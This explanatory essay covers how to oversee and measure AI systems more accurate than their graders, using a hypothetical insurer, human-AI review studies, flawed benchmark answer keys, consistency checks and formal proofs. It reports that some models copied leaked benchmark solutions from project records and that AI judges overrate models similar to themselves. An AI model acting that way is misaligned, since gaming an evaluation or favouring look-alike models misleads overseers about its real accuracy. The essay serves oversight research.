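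The chatbots in these experiments are now old. The insurer's reviewers know more about medicine than the freelancers did, which should help them, at least for now. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. They found signs that participants had answered the questions they knew and left the rest to the chatbot, a strategy that works only while people know things the system doesn't.

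In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through written cases, and their expertise didn't close the gap with GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 earlier experiments, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, suggests a wider pattern. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

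### When there is little to find

Reviewing a system that is nearly always right is dull. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's next step stop paying close attention. The paper connects this to what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system automates more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared to step in when necessary.

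There is some evidence that doctors lose skill after they start working with AI. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Other changes over those months could explain the drop. But if reviewers' skills do fade, the comparison with an unaided person becomes easier to pass because the unaided person does worse.

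Even alert people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Older research on vigilance had suggested the same effect, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the signals in those studies vanished after a moment. By contrast, a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, and a patient's file stays on the desk.

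In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the idea that people miss rare targets because they want much more evidence before they report one. People's ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change when targets were rare. The researchers found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

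They also found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than their average. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of cases, and few experiments went below 1%. The insurer's errors are rarer, at 0.1% of rulings, and finding them involves reading as well as looking at pictures.

Telling people after every case whether they were right made the effect larger. Caruso and colleagues think this is because nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. If the insurer gave its reviewers feedback on every ruling, they would learn 999 times in 1,000 that the system had been correct.

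### What a flag is worth

The rarity of errors also makes most flags wrong, however attentive the reviewers are. The share of flags that mark real errors depends on the error rate as well as the reviewers' two rates:

share of flags that are real = (error rate × catch rate) ÷ (error rate × catch rate + share of correct rulings × false-alarm rate)

Of the insurer's 20,580 flags, 600 were real errors and 19,980 were false alarms, so only about 3% of flags, or one in 34, were correct.

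Improving the system lowers the share of reviewers' flags that are real errors. With the earlier version, reviewers caught 9,000 errors a year. At the same 2% false-alarm rate, they would have raised 19,800 false alarms, so 31% of their flags would have been real. The newer version makes far fewer errors for them to catch, but the number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all rulings were already correct.

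If the insurer reversed every ruling that a reviewer flagged, it would correct 600 errors but turn 19,980 correct rulings into wrong ones, raising the total number of errors from 1,000 to 20,380. If all errors are equally harmful, automatic reversal does more good than harm only when the false-alarm rate is below about 0.06%.

A flag should therefore lead to a closer look. If a second reviewer with the same two rates read only the flagged files, and her mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's, she would confirm 360 real errors and about 400 false alarms. Nearly half of the remaining flags would then mark real errors. A specialist panel that spends a day on each file would need about 760 days instead of 20,580. However, the second reviewer would wrongly dismiss 240 errors that the first had caught.

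The insurer can also ask its reviewers to flag more readily or less readily. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such judgements, shows what to expect. In its simplest form, it assumes that a reviewer's evidence of error follows a bell curve of the same width for correct and incorrect rulings, with the curve for incorrect ones further along the scale. A reviewer flags everything beyond some point on that scale. Without becoming any better at telling right from wrong, the insurer's reviewers could then work at any of these settings:

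| False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Errors caught, about | False alarms, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 390 | 5,000 |
| 2% | 60% | 600 | 20,000 |
| 5% | 75% | 750 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 85% | 850 | 100,000 |

The low-prevalence effect pushes reviewers towards the top row. Moving from a 2% to a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 150 more errors but raise 30,000 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much work it takes to check a flag.

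### Planted errors

These calculations require a catch rate, which the insurer can't work out from its flags. The insurer can measure it by planting errors. It takes rulings that a specialist panel has confirmed, changes some from right to wrong, and mixes them into the reviewers' ordinary work. It then counts how many the reviewers flag, and removes the planted rulings before they can affect a patient.

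If reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The insurer can then estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If reviewers found 600 real errors that year, the system probably made about 1,000. The margin of error on the catch rate gives a range of roughly 900 to 1,130.

Airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that adds images of guns and explosives to X-rays of travellers' bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

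Planting errors gives an accurate estimate of how many real errors a system made only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Suppose the system made 1,000 real errors and reviewers found 600 of them, but the insurer planted obvious errors and reviewers caught 90% of those. The insurer would estimate that the system had made only 667 errors (600 / 0.9). This mistake is easy to make because the errors that remain in a good system tend to be hard to spot, and nobody knows quite what the unnoticed ones look like.

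Planting errors may also make reviewers better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with a planted T to a block of 250 ordinary ones helped the students find a larger share of the Ts in the ordinary displays. A burst of practice displays, half of them with a T, worked about as well. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that they rose in an earlier study of such bursts.

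But when students searched for two different letters, the benefit was mainly for the letter researchers planted more often. An insurer that planted only overlooked allergies might train its reviewers to find mainly that kind of error. It would also have to plant about 19,400 errors a year to make wrong rulings seem common, raising their share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve the catch rate over double screening, which uses two readers. For the insurer, planted errors may be more useful for measuring reviewers than for improving them.

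### AI models as reviewers

AI reviewers can read every ruling without getting bored. One way developers and researchers use them is critique, in which one model lists possible faults in another model's output and a person checks the list. This can make faults that are hard to find easy to check. A doctor who would never have noticed an allergy on page 112 of a file can confirm it in seconds once a critic has pointed it out. But the critic may also raise false alarms, or miss a serious fault and leave the doctor thinking that the file has no problems.

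In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Each copy has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method works if it is easier to argue persuasively for a true answer than for a false one. Hearing only one side can be risky. Recchia and colleagues describe experiments by Khan and colleagues in which a single AI adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. As the adviser got stronger, the judges agreed with it more and became less accurate.

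Recchia and colleagues tried a simple form of debate in their experiment with 192 participants. Half of them read AI-written arguments for both answers before talking to the chatbot. This group was 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant overall benefit. But the group was clearly more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar gain with weak AI models as judges, but those judges did worse when the main debater was right.

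That trade-off would be expensive for the insurer. Suppose hearing both sides raised its reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 80% and their false-alarm rate from 2% to 3%. They would catch 200 more errors but raise nearly 10,000 more false alarms.

### When reviewers miss the same errors

The insurer could instead have several reviewers read each ruling and investigate if any of them objects. How much this helps depends on whether they miss different errors. Take two reviewers who each miss 40%. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the general formula for reviewers who each miss a share p is:

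share that both miss = p² + correlation × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers would miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28% of errors, or 280 of the insurer's 1,000 instead of 160.

Adding more reviewers may not fix this. One way to get a correlation of 0.5 is for a quarter of all errors to lie in a blind spot that every reviewer shares, while each reviewer independently misses a fifth of the rest. A larger panel then soon stops helping:

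| Reviewers | Errors all miss, if independent | Errors all miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 25.6% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 25.0% |

Meanwhile the false alarms keep growing. Five independent reviewers with a 2% false-alarm rate would between them flag about 96,000 correct rulings.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of how far AI models share mistakes, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, their score is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. For two equally accurate models, this score equals the correlation in the formula above.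 Goel and colleagues refined it by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each answer.

The researchers then had nine models judge other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. The higher marks were partly deserved, because models that resemble a good judge tend to be good themselves. But the link remained for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

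*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Random picking is a low baseline, since some wrong answers seem plausible to almost everyone and a few answers marked wrong may be correct. Even so, some pairs made very similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

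Choosing a reviewer from another company helps only a little. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Both teams studied models from 2025 or earlier and mostly used exam questions, so the figures may not apply to long rulings by current systems.

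Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the answer key for marking others. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they shared. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. An insurer whose reviewing model is weaker than its treatment-approval system should expect the reviewer to mark some correct decisions as wrong.

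The insurer can check its own reviewers for shared blind spots by giving them the same planted errors. If two reviewers each miss 80 out of 200 and their misses are independent, they should miss about 32 of the same errors. If they both miss the same 56, the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and the insurer might do better to replace one of them with a less accurate reviewer who misses different errors.

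### Combining people and AI

People may make different mistakes from AI reviewers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people and AI on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a factual claim is true. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three people as the human answer. The human answer was right on 62.5% of the questions, and the answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the human answer was right and Sonnet's was wrong, so a perfect method for choosing between the two would have scored 78%.

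The correlation between human and AI mistakes was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the mistakes of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. If those correlations applied to the insurer's reviewers, a person and an AI who each miss 40% of errors would both miss about 26% of them, while two AIs with the same miss rate would both miss about 30%. The difference is modest but worthwhile. Shi and colleagues chose questions that models found difficult, so the gain from pairing a person with an AI would be smaller on tasks where the AI is rarely wrong.

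In practice, rules for deciding whether to trust the person or the AI captured little of the possible gain. Across 260 combinations of data and confidence measures, even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the person or the AI alone, whichever scored higher.

Giving people AI help made them less useful as a check. In one arrangement, raters saw up to three answers from Sonnet, in random order, with reasons for each. On the questions Sonnet got wrong by itself, human accuracy was 37% without this help and 21% with it. Gemini had a similar effect when it split the questions into smaller parts and filled in most of the answers. Human accuracy rose on the questions the AI got right, so the loss didn't show in the overall averages. These comparisons weren't a controlled test of cause and effect, but they fit the results for mammograms and heart sounds.

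The best evidence that AI help raises catch rates comes from cancer screening. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. They caught 80.5% of cancers instead of 73.8%, counting cancers that appeared before the next screening as missed. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, and the reading workload fell by 44% with AI support. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. In a separate trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, AI support raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

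Sánchez suggests that AI helped in these trials because it drew attention to something a doctor could check by looking. GPT-4 gave physicians a whole diagnosis, and checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The screening trials also measured how well doctors find disease with AI's help, not how well they find the AI's mistakes. A tool for the insurer could still use the trials' approach. For example, when the system approves a standard dose, the tool could show the reviewer the patient's kidney results from the past five years side by side, without indicating whether the ruling is right.

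## Measuring a system that is more accurate than its graders

When overseers use reviewers' verdicts to measure how often a system is wrong, the reviewers' mistakes affect the measured error rate. Accepting a wrong answer leaves an error out of the count, and rejecting a correct one adds an error the system didn't make. Mistakes in an exam's answer key have the same effects, because a system that answers correctly loses a mark and a system that makes the same mistake as the key gains one.

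These problems matter more as the system gets better. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A system that gets 400 questions wrong would lose about 30 marks it deserved, which is few compared with its 400 real errors. A system that gets everything right would score 95%, and all 50 of its apparent errors would be errors in the key.

### Correcting for the graders' mistakes

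Graders are reviewers whose verdicts an overseer uses to estimate an error rate. They flag some wrong outputs and some correct ones, so the share of all outputs that they flag is:

observed rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

An overseer who knows the graders' catch rate and false-alarm rate can rearrange this to find the true error rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

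Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test.

The insurer's reviewers flag 2.058% of rulings. With a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the formula gives 0.058% ÷ 58% = 0.1%, which is correct. But if the insurer believes that the false-alarm rate is 2.1%, the estimate turns negative, as though the system made fewer than no errors:

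| Assumed false-alarm rate | Assumed catch rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 60% | 0.10% |
| 2.1% | 60% | −0.07% |
| 1.9% | 60% | 0.27% |
| 2.0% | 50% | 0.12% |
| 2.0% | 70% | 0.09% |

A mistake of ten percentage points in the catch rate barely changes the estimate, but a mistake of a tenth of a point in the false-alarm rate ruins it. Nearly all the flags are false alarms, so the formula subtracts the false-alarm rate from a flag rate that is almost equal to it, and a small mistake in either is large compared with the difference. A less accurate system would be easier to measure. If it erred on 10% of rulings, the reviewers would flag 7.8%, and assuming a false-alarm rate of 2.1% would give an estimate of 9.8%.

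An overseer therefore has to know the graders' false-alarm rate to within a smaller margin than the one they want for the system's error rate. To place the system's error rate between 0.08% and 0.12%, the insurer would need to know the false-alarm rate to within about 0.012 percentage points. Measuring a rate of 2% that precisely, with 95% confidence, takes about 5.6 million rulings that the insurer already knows to be correct, and the system makes only a million rulings a year. Even if the insurer knew both of the graders' rates exactly, chance variation in one year's flags could put the estimate anywhere between about 520 and 1,480 errors.

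The insurer can avoid the subtraction by having a specialist panel investigate every flag and discard the false alarms. The result then depends on the panel's false-alarm rate. If the panel marked one correct ruling in 1,000 as an error, the insurer would count about 20 errors in a performance audit of 10,000 rulings instead of ten.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an answer key or automatic tests. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags. A month later, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of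 the original 350, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these "small but critical errors". Models' rankings stayed similar on the corrected version, but their scores all rose, which suggests that the faulty key had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's commentary, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the hardest tier before the correction and 72.5% after it. The faulty problems can account for most of that rise. Epoch changed or removed 19 of the 50 problems in this tier, so a model that solved 72.5% of the other 31 and got no credit on the faulty ones would have scored 45%. The remaining ten points could be due to chance, since the tier has only 50 problems, or to a difference in how the model was run.

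According to Digital Applied, earlier human reviews had found errors in only about 1 problem in 20. If so, the reviewers missed most of the errors in an answer key that expert mathematicians had written and vetted. AI models helped find those errors, so a system that is more accurate than its graders can also help correct the graders.

Software benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks drawn from real programming projects. In each task, a model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, which is then checked with hidden tests, most of them written for the original human fix. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve them consistently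 in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

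OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an AI filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks after examining the tasks, their tests and models' attempts. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and the engineers judged 249, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. A forum user's audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

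Those figures don't quite measure the same thing, because OpenAI also counted tests that were too easy to pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%. An incomplete fix could pass these tests, so errors could go undetected. The best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 30% of tasks were broken, the sound ones could contribute at most 70 percentage points, so the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

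### Asking experts to settle disagreements

Having experts recheck a whole answer key is expensive. They can avoid most of the work by checking only the cases where the system and the key disagree, but they will then miss every error the two share.

Suppose the system gets 40 questions wrong on the exam with 1,000 questions and 50 wrong answers in the key. On ten of those 40, it gives the same wrong answer as the key. The system and the key therefore disagree on 70 questions. Only the key is wrong on 40 of them, and only the system is wrong on the other 30. Before the experts review these disagreements, the system's error rate appears to be 7%. After they settle every disagreement correctly, it appears to be 3%. The true rate is 4%, but the experts miss the ten shared errors because they review only disagreements.

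Similarly, a panel at the insurer that settled all 20,580 disagreements between the reviewers and the system would never open the 400 files in which a reviewer had accepted a wrong ruling.

The audit of SWE-bench Verified had this weakness because it covered only tasks that a model often failed. It was likely to find tests that rejected good work, but a task with tests that were too lenient would usually have counted as solved and been left out. The audit of SWE-bench Pro began with every task and did find lenient tests, but the engineers saw only the 286 tasks that the AI filter had flagged. Any kind of fault that the filter overlooked could remain in the other 445.

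An overseer can reduce the problem by also giving the experts a random sample of agreements. In the exam, 930 agreements contain ten shared errors, so a sample of 100 would include about one. That is enough to show that shared errors exist, but far too few to measure them well.

The experts also have to judge independently. OpenAI had its engineers form an opinion of each task before reading the AI analysis. This is sensible, but people may still abandon a correct first answer when they see a wrong one from an AI, as happened in the heart-sound experiment.

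### Questions with withheld answers

Overseers can instead set tasks whose answers they already know and the system has never seen. First Proof is a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved when they set them as a challenge for AI. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and posted its attempts in February 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the company at first believed its proof for the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The company thought at least five of the ten attempts had a high chance of being correct.

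A proof can be hard to grade even when the grader knows the answer, because the AI may have used a different method. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the test's organisers paid experts to mark the second round of solutions over two days at Harvard. Reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more. The mathematician Lauren Williams called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

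Withheld answers can also leak. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. Answers to SWE-bench Pro leaked more directly. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

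An overseer can look for leaks by comparing scores on tasks that a developer has seen with scores on tasks it hasn't. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has many of its solutions, but Epoch AI holds some back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the first three tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions were held back. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Epoch had not yet corrected the answer key. The model also solved a problem that no earlier model had solved and whose answer Epoch had kept secret, apparently with the help of a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work.

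The deeper limitation of testing a system against withheld answers is that somebody has to know the answers. For some tasks this is easy to arrange. A tester can multiply two large prime numbers and ask the system to factor the product. Most judgements can't be built from a known answer like this, so the withheld answers come from problems that people have solved. A good score on those problems is weaker evidence that the system is accurate on problems people can't solve.

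### Finding contradictions

If a system gives two answers that can't both be right, at least one is wrong. An overseer can find such contradictions without knowing the correct answer, so the overseer doesn't need to be better than the system at the task.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. One test used a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Swapping the colours of all the pieces, mirroring the board and giving the move to the other side produces an equivalent position, so the engine's assessment should match. In some positions it gave opposite assessments. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to forecast sports records in different years. A record such as the fastest 100 metres can only improve or stay the same, but some of the forecasts had records getting worse. In a third test, an AI judge denied a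 defendant bail, then granted it after the researchers added a crime to his record.

Paleka and colleagues extended the method in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), scoring each contradiction by how much a gambler could win from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. For each candidate, a gambler could sell the forecaster a 60-cent bet that pays $1 if that candidate wins. He collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so he makes at least 20 cents. The researchers found that forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to be more accurate once the results came in. Consistency is therefore a useful early signal of a forecast's accuracy, which nobody can measure when the forecast is made.

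The insurer could resubmit 50,000 files with the same medical facts in different words. Suppose the system changes its ruling on 60 of them. If only one ruling in each pair can be right, each of these 60 pairs contains exactly one error, so the system made at least 60 errors in 100,000 rulings. Its true error rate of 1 in 1,000 implies about 100 errors. The other 40 would be in 20 pairs where the system made the same error twice. Contradictions therefore give only a minimum error rate, but they are an efficient way to find errors. A panel would find an error in each of the 60 pairs, whereas only one in 34 reviewer flags is real.

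The method finds only errors that depend on something the overseer thinks to change. If the system wrongly refuses requests from clinics with "research" on their letterhead, swapping the letterhead will reveal the error, but rewording the medical notes won't. A system can also be perfectly consistent and wrong. A forecaster that gave a 50% chance to every event and to its opposite would never contradict itself on such a pair, but its forecasts would be uninformative.

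### Formal proof and OpenAI's manuscripts

In mathematics, an overseer sometimes doesn't need a skilled grader. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write formal proofs for a computer to check. If the checker accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, even if few people understand the argument.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. The manuscripts covered 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain mistakes.

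OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that the other two relied on a construction that failed for the same reason. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the mistakes, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

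Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but they are only the ones in which problems have been found so far, and the error rate could be much higher. By late November only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results that nobody had formalised. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve.

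The manuscripts are slow to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse* that a senior colleague couldn't understand one about a favourite problem of his. She asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, and it labelled at least one prominent result a serious hallucination. This is a reason to recheck the result, but not much evidence that it is false, because weaker AI judges often reject correct work they couldn't have produced themselves.

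A Lean proof removes most of these doubts about the reasoning, but Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 minus 5 equals 0. Someone could therefore state that subtracting 5 from a natural number never gives a negative result, and Lean would accept a proof, even though the claim is false in everyday arithmetic. A careful reader would spot this mismatch at once, but a research-level statement can rest on many definitions, and a small mistake in any of them can turn a hard problem into an easy one.

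Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* acknowledges this risk in a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems stated in Lean. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already formalised 50, and Epoch directed an AI to formalise the other 18. Epoch says its staff are not Lean experts and the statements may contain errors, so it was looking for experts to review them.

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not match the version that people read. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to the problem of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. The company released a written proof together with a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge, compared the two and found that one step of the written proof, Lemma 8.6, claimed a stronger estimate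 than the Lean code it cited. Lean had never checked the stronger claim, so the Lean check couldn't show that the written proof was correct.

This probably doesn't undermine the solution. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem with a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can rely on the Lean version to know whether the equations can break down, as long as it states the problem correctly, but they still have to check the paper if they want to understand why or use Lemma 8.6 in their own work.

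Formal proof makes the human task smaller, because an expert can check a statement and its definitions without following the hundreds of pages that prove it. In October, OpenAI said its model had made progress on another famous problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. The physicists said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it, and checking an ordinary written proof of that length could take a long time.

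The insurer's engineers could use formal proof for small parts of its system, for example to show that the software never approves a drug on the patient's list of allergies. The proof would hold for every file, including unusual ones that no tester would think of. But it would not cover a patient whose only record of a penicillin allergy is a line in an old letter that reads "bad reaction to antibiotics, 2019".

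## Judging decisions by their outcomes

An overseer who has no answer key or proof to check decisions against can still wait and see how they turn out. For example, someone who can't tell a good move from a bad one in Go can count how many games a program wins. The strongest version of this idea is that a long record of results can show that a system decides well even if nobody can judge any single decision. This is attractive when a system outperforms its overseers, because counting wins takes no more skill when the player is better.

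### Letting the results decide

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. People can count a program's wins without understanding its moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that the program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. A later program, KataGo, beat ELF OpenGo after less than 4% of the training its strongest versions later received. The 20-game record against professionals is short, though, because a program that lost one game in ten would still win 20 in a row about 12% of the time.

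Forecasts work in the same way. If the treatment-approval system gives one patient a 30% chance of relapse, no reviewer can check the figure. If it gives 1,000 patients a 30% chance, about 300 of them should relapse. Statisticians often grade a set of forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three of ten patients relapse. A doctor who gave all ten a 30% chance scores 0.21. A system that gave 70% to four patients, including the three who relapsed, and 10% to the other six scores 0.082. The doctor got the overall rate right but couldn't tell which patients were more likely to relapse. Forecasters also get their best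 expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, but 0.25 if she says 10%. With only ten patients the system might have been lucky, so a serious comparison would need hundreds.

In breast screening, the outcome to watch is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Counting them doesn't require rereading mammograms. In the MASAI trial, the AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

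The trial's main aim was to show that AI support didn't raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. It narrowly met that aim, since the data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Each group had about 53,000 women, and the difference between the groups was about 11 cancers. The result is good evidence that AI-supported reading doesn't let through many more cancers, but it doesn't establish that it lets through fewer.

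Records like these are strong evidence when the outcome measures what matters and arrives soon enough to act on, and when the overseer sees the outcome of every decision and can attribute it to that decision.

### An outcome that measures what matters

Winning is the whole purpose of playing Go, whereas breast screening is meant to prevent deaths without treating women who would have been fine. As Sánchez points out, the MASAI trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis, the finding of cancers that would never have harmed the patient.

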